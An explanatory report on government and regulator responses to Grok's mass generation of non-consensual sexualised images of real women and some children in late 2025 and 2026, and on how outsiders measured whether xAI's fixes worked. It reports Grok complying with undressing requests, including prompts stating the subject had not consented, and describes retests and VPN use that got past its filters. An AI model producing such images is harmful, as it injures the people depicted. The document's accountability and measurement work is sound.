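# How Governments Responded to AI-Generated Sexual Deepfakes, and What Worked

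## The Grok scandal and who had the power to respond

Grok is an AI chatbot that the American company xAI released in November 2023. It answers questions and makes and edits images. People can use it through its own app and website, or publicly on X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter, where Grok has its own account. In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of X users began replying to photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, asking Grok to undress them. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same threads. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. By mid-January, authorities in Asia, Europe and the Americas had sent X demands, opened investigations or blocked the chatbot.

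Each of these pictures was a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a nude or sexual image of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The user requested the picture, xAI (the "developer") built and ran the system that made it, and X distributed it. Most laws bind only one or two of these three parties, which is why the responses varied so much.

### From four steps to one

People have made such images with AI since at least December 2017, when Reddit users pasted celebrities' faces onto nude bodies. The early models took technical skill and gave uneven results. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the multi-million-dollar trade in nudify services that followed in the 2020s. These are websites, apps or bots whose main purpose is to turn an ordinary photo into a nude or sexual one. A customer with no technical knowledge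 can upload a yearbook or social media photo and get the result within minutes.

Sexual deepfakes had already spread widely in two incidents in 2024. In January, fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 47 million views before it was removed. Microsoft changed its Designer image tool to prevent a repeat. In August, South Korean journalists exposed Telegram chat rooms where members traded fake sexual images of students, teachers and other women they knew. Police then made a wave of arrests, and South Korea passed a tougher law.

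According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to take four steps. The abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private, and publish it elsewhere. Each step took skill, money or effort, and time passed between making the image and publishing it. The Grok account on X combined all four steps into one. The tool was already on the platform, and usually so was the photo. A user only had to reply to a post, and Grok would generate the image and immediately publish it in the thread, where the person shown and her followers could see it. The feature was also free at first, within daily limits.

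The targets included private individuals as well as celebrities. Fontana and colleagues sampled public Grok conversations in February and March 2026, after xAI's first fixes, and private individuals still made up 22.7% of the targets they identified. About four in five targets were feminine-presenting.

The change also altered what authorities could do. Ding and colleagues map the many outside companies that a nudify service depends on, such as hosting firms, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment processors. A regulator who cannot find the operator can still go to these suppliers. With Grok, one corporate group owned the model, the interface and the distribution channel. X Corp. and xAI had been sister companies under one parent since March 2025, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became the owner of that parent in February 2026. Authorities therefore knew whom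 to contact but had few suppliers to pressure. The app stores were the main exception, and on 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their own rules against the X and Grok apps.

Grok is also a general-purpose image tool, meaning it can make or edit all kinds of images, including intimate ones if people misuse it. An authority can reasonably try to shut down a nudify service, because its purpose is to make undressed images of people. Grok's image feature has many lawful uses, so the argument with xAI was mainly about safeguards, the technical and organisational measures meant to stop a system from producing forbidden output. Other developers have had the same problem on a smaller scale. WIRED found people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit ordinary photos of women so that they appeared in bikinis, though OpenAI and Google place stricter limits on their tools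 than xAI did.

### Three ways to reach Grok

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest official description of the product. It presents the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses and distinguishes three routes.

- **The Grok account on X**, which xAI operates. A user tags the account in a thread and it replies there. Everything it makes in a public thread is public by default. The account could generate images from March 2025 and edit existing ones from about a month later.
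- **Grok inside X**, a chatbot that X Corp. offers within the platform. Other people can see its output only if the user shares a link. On 23 and 24 December 2025 X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including pictures that other people had posted.
- **The separate Grok app and website**, which xAI operates. Here too the output stays private until the user shares it.

The button is hard to place in this scheme because it appears on X but takes users to grok.com to edit the picture. They can then download the picture or post it back to X. Restricting the account therefore does not affect the button.

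xAI regarded the account as just another door to the same service, and did not assess its privacy risks separately. The Commissioner disagreed, because a picture that the account makes reaches everyone who can see the thread. On this point the Commissioner has much the better of it: the collapse of four steps into one happened on the account and nowhere else. On the other two routes, publishing the image remained a second, deliberate act.

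Inconsistent product names can mislead anyone drafting or reading an order. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), in a case brought by the Dutch anti-abuse foundation Offlimits, uses "Grok-in-X" for conversations with the Grok account. The judgment quotes a letter in which the companies' own lawyers used the same phrase for the chatbot inside X and listed the account separately.

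### From the first reports to mid-January

The first public warning came within weeks of the Grok account gaining the ability to edit images. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed users asking Grok to undress women in photos they had posted. The news site 404 Media published the story on 6 May 2025 in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025). Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that Grok refused requests for full nudity but replied in the thread with a version of the woman in lingerie or a bikini. After the story ran, Grok began to refuse such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. By the end of the year, however, the account was granting the same sort of request in bulk.

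In July 2025 xAI replaced its image model with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit and included a "spicy mode" for adult content. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said it warned xAI in August that people would use the tool to make nudes, according to outlets including Deepfake Watch. CNN reported, in a story republished by KEYT, that in the weeks before the December surge Musk complained at a meeting about the limits on Grok Imagine, and three senior xAI safety staff left, including the head of product safety.

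The "Edit Image" button arrived just before Christmas, and Musk promoted it on or around 29 December. The Commissioner found that the complaints mainly concerned the account, which had been able to edit photos since the spring. Reports on the scandal often treat the button as its cause, and the dates fit. The button may have drawn attention to editing in general, or users may have copied one another. The companies' submissions to the Commissioner do not establish which explanation is correct.

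X Corp. and xAI say they learned of the problem on 28 December and started their crisis procedure that day. The Grok account also posted an apology that day for an image of two girls in sexualised clothing, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. A post by a chatbot's account is poor evidence of its developer's decisions, and the images continued to appear. *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (Olson, 2026) describes the case of Julie Yukari, who posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress with her cat. Within hours, users had tagged Grok under it and AI-made nudes of her were circulating on X.

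Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, that users could still get sexualised edits of women from Grok as late as 6 January. xAI answered his questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". X's safety team said that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and repeated Musk's statement that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That placed the responsibility on users, and the companies took the same position with the Canadian Commissioner months later.

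### What xAI changed, and when

On 9 January 2026, the Grok account stopped making images for people without a paid X subscription and sent them a link to subscribe. Many headlines reported that xAI had put image editing behind a paywall. Hart (2026), in *No, Grok hasn't paywalled its deepfake image feature*, pointed out that the limit covered only replies by the account. The edit button, the Grok tab inside X, the app and the website all remained free. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that the measure turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

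On 14 January, X's safety team announced two measures (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The first stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, paying or not. The second was a geoblock, a restriction by country, that stopped people from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, through the account or Grok inside X, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". xAI did not name the countries. The announcement did not mention Grok's separate app and website, and within two days reporters at The Guardian had used Grok to make videos of real women stripping to bikinis.

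Around 19 March, free users found that they could no longer use Grok Imagine, though xAI had made no formal announcement. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* describes two days of complaints, including from paying users, while the Grok account blamed a glitch or high demand. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reports that an xAI employee confirmed Imagine was now for subscribers only and gave growth in users as the reason. This sourcing is thin, and LatestLY itself rated the story as needing more research. But xAI later listed the same restriction among its safeguards when it answered the Canadian Commissioner. If the employee's explanation was right, xAI restricted access for commercial reasons and then presented the restriction as a safety measure when a regulator asked. xAI also told the Commissioner that free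 users could still generate a limited amount of content in the app's chat tab, so the paywall was still incomplete.

The companies have given different authorities different dates for the January fixes. They told the Canadian Commissioner that the account had stopped answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people on 8 January, and that they extended the block to Grok inside X and to the separate app and website on 14 January. Their lawyers told Offlimits that worldwide limits on images of real people in revealing clothing had been in place "as of at least 20 January", and that stronger protections for minors dated from about 4 January. Both statements may be true, since a company can tighten the same filter several times. The Amsterdam judge was unconvinced about the scope of the fixes, and asked why the measures of 4 and 20 January seemed to leave out the standalone app.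 An authority that accepts a developer's date for a fix should also ask whether the fix covers the account, Grok inside X, and the separate app and website.

### Who could act

X was already under pressure from several governments and regulators when its safety team made its announcement on 14 January. India's IT ministry had sent X a formal notice on 2 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had given X until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation three days later. The European Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot on 10 and 11 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the 14th. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) logged these steps as they happened. With so many steps in under two weeks,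 and constant press coverage, the order of events alone cannot show which one led xAI to act.

Each authority's power depended on which companies and routes its law covered. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks they create. Because the Act covers platforms, the investigation that the European Commission opened under it on 26 January concerns Grok's features within X. Privacy law binds any company that handles personal data, and the Canadian Commissioner applied it to both companies and all three routes. All the companies involved were before the Amsterdam court: xAI, X Corp., and the Irish company that provides X in Europe. In the United States, no federal regulator had taken official action by 16 January. Members of Congress wrote letters and posted criticism, and a state opened the first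 formal investigation.

The options run from a letter that a ministry can send the same day to legislation that may take years.

| Tool | Whom it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a deadline | The platform | India: the IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done (2 January 2026) |
| Blocking the service | Users in the country, who lose access | Indonesia: the government blocked Grok (10 January) |
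| Investigation under online safety law | The platform | United Kingdom: Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which requires services to protect users from illegal content (12 January) |
| Privacy law | Developer and platform | Canada: the Privacy Commissioner opened complaints against xAI and X Corp. (15 January) |
| Court order | Whichever companies the claimant sues | Netherlands: an Amsterdam judge issued bans backed by penalty payments (26 March) |
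| Action against nudify services and their suppliers | Operators, search engines, payment companies | United States: state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment processors |
| Ban on tools that make intimate images | Developers and sellers of the tools | United Kingdom: the government announced plans to ban nudify services (12 January) |
| Criminal law for users, removal duties for platforms | Users and platforms | United States: the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes publishing such images a crime and makes platforms remove them when a victim reports them |

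## How to measure whether a developer changed its product

Any of these tools can lead a developer to announce a change, but the product has to be tested to see whether it changed, and an early test can mislead. Someone who tested Grok in June 2025, after the first press reports, would probably have found it refusing requests to undress women and recorded a success. Six months later, it was granting such requests in bulk.

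A "measured change" is a change in a product, its availability or its output that someone other than the developer has observed and dated. A "symbolic response" is an official action after which nobody can show such a change. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. How often did the product make forbidden images before anyone acted?
2. On what date did the developer change something, and on which routes into the product?
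3. What did an outsider find afterwards, using the same method as before?
4. What did an outsider find some months later?
5. Why credit this authority rather than another one, the press, or the developer's commercial interests?

For the January 2026 fixes to the Grok account on X, the first three questions have fair answers and the fourth has a partial one. The fifth is much harder to answer. For Grok's separate app and website, nobody outside xAI can answer even the first question.

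### Ranking the evidence

The developer's own statement is the weakest evidence. X's safety team said on 14 January that only paying users could now edit images. The next day, Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still alter pictures with the "Edit Image" button. The Associated Press found the same, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. A statement is still useful because it gives a date and a claim that others can test. Statements to a regulator or a court deserve more weight than a post on X, since false statements to them can have legal consequences.

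A better method is for outsiders to retest the system after its developer says the problem is fixed, to see whether it still produces forbidden output. One forbidden image proves that the safeguard has a hole, but one refusal proves very little, because a different wording might have worked. A retest also shows what a determined user can get, which may be far from what most users get. Retests are more useful if the testers send many prompts, record the access route, country and account type, and try the same prompts on rival products.

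The best evidence is a count of real output before and after the change, using the same sampling and definition both times. This measures how much abuse is happening, which matters most to victims and regulators. But it works only where outsiders can see the output, so it can cover the Grok account but not private chats in the app. It also depends on data that the company may withhold. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues requested public data from X under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to ask for it, but X refused. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch.

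In January, several authorities accepted the weakest kind of evidence. Ofcom called X's announcement "a welcome development", though it kept its investigation open, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully.

### Counting the images at the peak

Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the European non-profit AI Forensics, published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the Grok account had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. Google's Gemini model then labelled the apparent age and gender of anyone shown, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.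 A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. Bouchaud did not claim that the sample was representative.

Gemini also judged that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes children in ordinary clothes, so it is not the share of sexualised images of children. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images, or 0.15% of the sample, that showed young women or girls, some of them very young, in minimal attire.

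Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, counted the Grok account's images for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that these made up 85% of Grok's images, and that the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new ones an hour. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, had earlier found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, or 60 an hour, in the images it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. That is less than a hundredth of Oh's figure. Grok's output was growing fast in those days, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative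 and tried to count only images made without consent.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) measured the growth for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using figures from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to identify women and one to classify images as sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

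These totals do not fit well with Oh's. The Times figure works out to about 20,000 images of all kinds an hour. If 6,700 an hour was 85% of Grok's output, Oh's total was about 7,900 an hour. An unusually quiet day is unlikely to explain the gap, because X's head of product said on 6 January that traffic over four days had broken the platform's records. Either Oh's collection missed more than half of the images or Tweet Binder's total is too high.

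The largest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, its researchers classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, which gave the widely quoted figures of about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 of children. Each sampled image therefore stands for about 230.

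The figure for children therefore rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and each wrong guess at someone's age changes the total by another 230. The larger figure, three million, is an estimate of all sexualised images, so the number of non-consensual intimate images among them must be smaller. The Center counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The news agency AFP pointed out that the Center did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the people shown.

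Figures like these lose their definitions and dates as people repeat them. In April, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to Musk that Grok had reportedly produced 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women and 23,000 of children in the same nine days of December 2025. The Times's figure for women covers nine days, but only one of them was in December. The Center's figure for children covers eleven days.

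### What outsiders found after the fixes

AI Forensics came closest to a true before-and-after count. In *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, published on 20 January 2026, it reported that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

The fall is large, and the same group counted the same thing on the same route both times, but the two samples come from different sets of users. Paying ("verified") users made 22% of the images before the paywall of 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards, according to the AI Forensics policy brief that accompanied the update. If paying users had always asked for fewer bikini pictures than other users, the share would have dropped even without a new filter. Comparing only paying users' images from before and after the paywall would have settled this. The brief also doesn't give the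 size of the second sample. Still, a filter probably explains part of the drop, since Conger and colleagues found that after mid-January Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, while still making images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Meanwhile, reporters kept testing whether Grok could still produce sexualized images. The most careful retest is in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to put the people in them into sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often told Grok, falsely, that the person had not agreed. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January,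 and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time.

The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. With so few prompts, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten if nothing had changed. The comparison with rivals is more useful because it shows that refusing was technically possible. Reuters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't apply to those.

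CBS News ran a smaller test on 26 January, the day the European Commission opened its investigation. Grok produced images of a consenting reporter in a transparent bikini, both in the free standalone app and through the Grok tool for verified users on X. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reports that the test worked from the UK and, through a virtual private network that disguises the user's location, from Belgium and the US. A test with one subject can't show how often Grok produces such images, but the result contradicts X's announcement for the routes CBS tried. It is also relevant to the geoblock discussed below.

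Later checks looked at what users had published. In April NBC News found dozens of AI-made sexual images and videos of real people posted on X over the previous month, according to a press statement from NCOSE (2026), an American campaign group against sexual exploitation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED went through hundreds of public links to creations on grok.com. It found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the subjects' consent, including some of celebrities and a politician. Grok.com does not show when a user made an image, although some of these had appeared on X only days before. WIRED could look only at links that users had made public, so what people make in private may be better or worse.

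Researchers told WIRED that the filters appeared to have reduced undressing images of real people, and that fewer were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. The Canadian Privacy Commissioner concluded that same month that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. The situation had probably improved, even though the companies had not supplied the evidence to prove it.

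### How the Delft team sampled and labelled

The study by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology is the best evidence of what the Grok account was doing some weeks after the fixes. After failing to get data from X, the team set up ten X accounts. At random times of day, each account visited the page that lists Grok's replies and collected the newest conversations, about twenty per visit. The team gathered just over 2 million conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available to examine in 50,041.

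The team then used an open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, to check whether the user in each of the 50,041 conversations had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and whether Grok had complied. To check compliance, Qwen3.5 compared the original photo with the result. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. A human reviewer checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all conversations. The share is 2.94% without the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

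On most days the share was in the low single digits, and on one day it passed 6%. Even without a baseline, this contradicts X's statement that it had stopped such edits for all users, which implied a rate close to zero. But the team collected no data from before the fixes, and states in its paper that it cannot tell whether the rate had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The 3% figure may be too low, for two reasons. First, users or X's moderators may have deleted the worst of the 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, although the share would have stayed below 6% even if all of them had contained an intimate image. Second, the reviewer saw only conversations that the model had flagged. Three of the researchers checked the model by labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. It caught about 98% of the true cases, which is consistent with a single miss. But nobody reviewed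 the other 47,000 or so unflagged conversations. If one in every hundred of those was a missed case, there would be more than 400 additional cases and the share would rise to about 4%. This is only a rough indication, because one miss is too few to extrapolate from with any confidence.

All the confirmed cases also came from only 839 users, and nine of them produced a fifth of the cases. X could have cut the count by a fifth by suspending those nine accounts, without changing the model. A falling count therefore does not by itself show that a developer improved its safeguards.

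### Why 53%, 6,700 an hour and 3% do not subtract

The table shows why these numbers don't establish that the share of abusive images fell from 53% to 3%.

| Who counted | When | What counted | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 20,000 images | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Any sexualised person, swimwear included | 20,000 images chosen at random | 65% |
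| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | 525,000 images | At least 41% |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | One day of the account's images | 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Anyone in minimal attire | Not stated | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 50,041 conversations with images | About 3% |

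Different methods can give different results for the same product. For example, the Grok account might post 100 images in one hour. In ten, Grok has put real women into underwear at strangers' request. Twenty show invented women in bikinis. Ten are beach photos of people who were already in swimwear, where the user only wanted a different sky. The other sixty are cartoons, charts and people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud's method counts the first 40 images and gives 40%. The Delft method counts only the ten images of real women in underwear and gives 10%. Oh's method gives a number per hour, which could be from 10 to 40 depending on how she treats the invented women and the beach photos.

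If xAI introduced a paywall and Grok made only ten images an hour, in the same mix as before, both percentages would stay the same and the hourly figure would drop by nine tenths. If xAI instead left access alone and blocked only the underwear edits of real women, the Delft figure would fall from 10% to zero. Bouchaud's would fall only from 40% to 33%, because 30 of the remaining 90 images would still show someone in minimal attire. A regulator with only Bouchaud's number would think that the block had barely worked, and one with only Oh's might see the drop caused by a paywall and think that xAI had started filtering images.

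In the real data, different groups measured shares from 41% to 85% in the same fortnight, so differences in method and in the exact days covered can move the result by more than 40 points even if the developer fixes nothing. The fall that AI Forensics measured, from 53% to below 10%, is the only one in the table measured with the same definition before and after.

One rough comparison suggests that image-making on the account shrank as well. In late December, Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok asked for an image. In the Delft sample, Grok made an image in about 2.5% of conversations. Not every request produces an image, and the paywall alone would have widened the gap between requests and images, so the comparison supports a large drop in volume but doesn't show its size.

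A better baseline may still be possible. The Delft team has published the instructions it gave its model, and AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both collected images at the peak. If either group still has its images and the requests that produced them, someone could label them by the Delft definition and compare the result with the 3%.

### Who gets the credit

Even if the account did change on 14 January, the change itself doesn't show which authority caused it. At least half a dozen authorities acted between 2 and 16 January, starting with India's notice and a French investigation and ending with a cease-and-desist letter from California's attorney general, and they all pressed for the same kind of change.

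Dates can rule out some possible causes. California's letter of 16 January cannot have caused X's announcement of 14 January. The count below 10% covers 13 and 14 January, so much of the fall probably happened before both X's announcement and California's investigation. That fits what the companies told the Canadian Commissioner, which is that they made the first fix to the account on 8 January. The companies are the only source for that date, but if it is right, the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and Ofcom's formal investigation came too late to explain the first fix. The remaining possible causes are the early letters, the public condemnations and the press. The blocks and Ofcom's investigation could still have influenced the wider measures of 14 January, so an authority's claim to success depends on which fix it means.

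A geoblock could in principle show whether a government's action caused a change. If a feature disappears in one country just after that country acts, and stays available everywhere else, the local authority is the obvious explanation. X announced a geoblock, but xAI did not name the countries it covered. When CBS tried the tool on 26 January, it worked from the UK, Belgium and the US, so CBS's tests found no local difference to credit to Ofcom or the European Commission.

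Other evidence could support an authority's claim to have caused a change. The developer may adopt a measure that only that authority had demanded, or act when no other authority is pressing it. Its internal documents may show what prompted the decision. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026, so such documents may exist, but outsiders will see them only if the Commission or a court publishes them. Until then, all anyone can say is that the first fixes followed a burst of official and public pressure.

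## Sending a notice with a deadline: India, Brazil and Japan

A notice is the quickest tool because an official can send one without getting a court order or first proving a violation. The official names the duties the company seems to have broken and asks for a fix and a report by a set date. But a notice alone can't force the company to act, so the company's response depends on what it thinks the sender will do next. In January 2026, India could threaten X's protection from lawsuits and Brazil could threaten fines, but Japan's AI law had no penalties.

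### India's notice of 2 January

On Friday 2 January, India's IT ministry wrote to X's chief compliance officer in the country. Rules from 2021 require large platforms to employ such an officer, who can be personally liable when the platform neglects its duties. According to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of Grok AI*, the ministry accused X of failing to exercise the "due diligence" that the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules require.

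Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, lists three demands that India made of X. X had to stop the creation and spread of illegal material immediately, suspend or delete the accounts of users who broke the rules, and audit Grok's technical design, including how it handles prompts and generates images. The audit and the order to stop the creation of such images required work on Grok, while X could meet the rest of the demands by moderating posts.

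India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave X 72 hours to send an "Action Taken Report". The report had to cover the technical and organisational measures adopted for Grok and the compliance officer's role in overseeing them, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content*. The ministry also reminded X that platforms must report certain crimes they know about, and that failing to do so can lead to prosecution.

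The ministry's main threat was that X could lose its legal immunity, often called safe harbour. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects a platform from liability for its users' posts as long as it meets certain duties. Losing that protection would not itself bring a fine, but it would expose X to an unpredictable number of cases from prosecutors and victims.

The threat was weaker for Grok's pictures, because the immunity covers what users post and X's own corporate group had built the system that made them. A court might decide that X never had immunity for them. But X relies on the same protection for everything else its users publish in India, so it had reason to take the warning seriously. Sinha writes that the ministry has often made this threat in disputes over content, and once sent law enforcement officers to deliver notices. Its tone was milder this time, which Sinha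 links to the Trump administration's hostility to rules on content and AI.

X asked for two more days, got them, and replied on the new deadline, 7 January. Its long reply described its removal policies, including the one on non-consensual intimate images. X acknowledged that the matter was serious, promised to follow Indian law, and reported that it had blocked the content the government had flagged. Hendrix and Jahangir recorded that by 8 January officials were telling the Indian press they were not fully satisfied. X had not set out what it had removed or what it would do to prevent a repeat. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reports that officials thought X had been unclear about specific changes to Grok, and that the ministry sent a second notice.

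On 11 January, unnamed government sources told reporters that X had accepted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised not to allow obscene imagery in future. People usually cite these figures as evidence of India's success, but no outsider is known to have checked them. It isn't clear whether X blocked the content everywhere or only for users in India, or whether the deleted accounts belonged to people who had asked Grok for the images. At the rate Genevieve Oh measured on 5 and 6 January, the Grok account produced 3,500 sexualised images in about half an hour. Oh's count was worldwide and India's share of it is unknown, but the comparison suggests that removal can do little while the tool keeps running.

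The argument that India brought about changes to Grok itself rests on timing. The companies say they first fixed the Grok account on 8 January, the day after India's deadline and the day before the deadline Ofcom had set in its letter of 5 January. The timing is suggestive, but the concessions that Indian officials reported on 11 January were about posts, accounts and future conduct. If X had changed the model to satisfy India, the officials would have had good reason to mention it.

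### India's 2026 rules on synthetic content

After sending the notices, the ministry issued amendments to the 2021 IT rules on 10 February, and they took effect on 20 February. It had planned the changes before the Grok scandal. Sinha describes an earlier text, from late 2025, that required a visible label to cover at least 10% of an AI-made image. The final rules dropped the fixed size and require a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata embedded in the file about where it came from.

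They also shortened the time for removing content. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. When someone complains about an intimate image of themselves, the platform has two hours, down from 24. The American limit for such complaints is 48 hours.

Labelling an image as fake does little for a woman whom a stranger has undressed with AI, and everyone already knew that the images on the Grok account were fake. The rules also contain a more relevant duty. Services that offer tools for making synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful material, such as non-consensual intimate images. This gives the ministry a standing legal basis for the demand it made of X in January, when it had to rely on general duties of diligence.

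The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that such short limits leave no time for human review and push platforms to remove posts automatically. The objection is strongest for the three-hour limit, because government orders can cover political speech and satire as well as abuse. It is weaker for complaints about intimate images, where the harm grows with every hour and the person complaining is usually the one in the picture. There is little good evidence on what platforms have done since February. The number of removed posts would not show whether the objection is right, because it would rise both if platforms complied faster and if they deleted lawful posts to be safe. Testing the objection would require comparing the times of complaints and removals and reading a sample of the removed posts.

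### Brazil's recommendation and order

Brazil started more slowly and asked for much more. In early January the ruling party, the congresswoman Erika Hilton and the consumer group Idec asked federal prosecutors to investigate Grok and suspend it, according to Dias (2026), in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*. The authorities did not suspend it. Santiago (2026), in *Brazil takes cautious approach on non-consensual sexual images from X's Grok*, reported that regulators did not see the whole platform as the problem and wanted X to make adjustments or face a more serious investigation.

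Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, had by then run its own tests of Grok. Between 9 and 16 January, its staff tested free web versions using photos of a colleague and no images of children (ANPD, 2026). When they asked for explicit nudes of a particular person without supplying a photo, Grok blurred the results, blocked the download and would not remove the blur. When they uploaded real photos, it changed the person's clothes and placed the person in an intimate, sexualised setting.

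The agency's tests did not include the Grok account on X, which was the source of nearly all the public images. The agency also did not record how many requests its staff made, which of two websites the photo edits worked on, or whether they worked before or after X announced its restrictions on 14 January. The tests show that the safeguards on a free web version could fail in mid-January, but not how often they did. Still, they gave the agency evidence to weigh against X's assurances, and the Indian ministry does not appear to have had any such evidence.

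The agency's legal reasoning may be useful to lawyers elsewhere. It argued that a synthetic picture of an identifiable person is personal data under Brazilian law, so generating one is data processing and needs a legal basis. It also argued that people who posted ordinary photos had not published them for use in sexual images, and that X had broken the trust it invited by forbidding such images in its terms. The agency noted that app stores rated Grok as suitable from age 12. In an earlier inquiry about training data, X had told the agency that its safety team considered Grok's overall risks minimal.

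On 20 January the agency acted together with the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF) and the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon). The joint recommendation of MPF, Senacon and ANPD contains five demands:

1. Stop Grok at once from making sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission, in every version and subscription plan.
2. Set up a procedure within 30 days to find, review and delete such material already on X.
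3. Enforce X's existing policies, suspend the accounts involved, and prove it in monthly reports from the end of February.
4. Give the people shown an accessible way to complain.
5. Write a data protection impact assessment of Grok's image editing, covering the risks that remain after safeguards.

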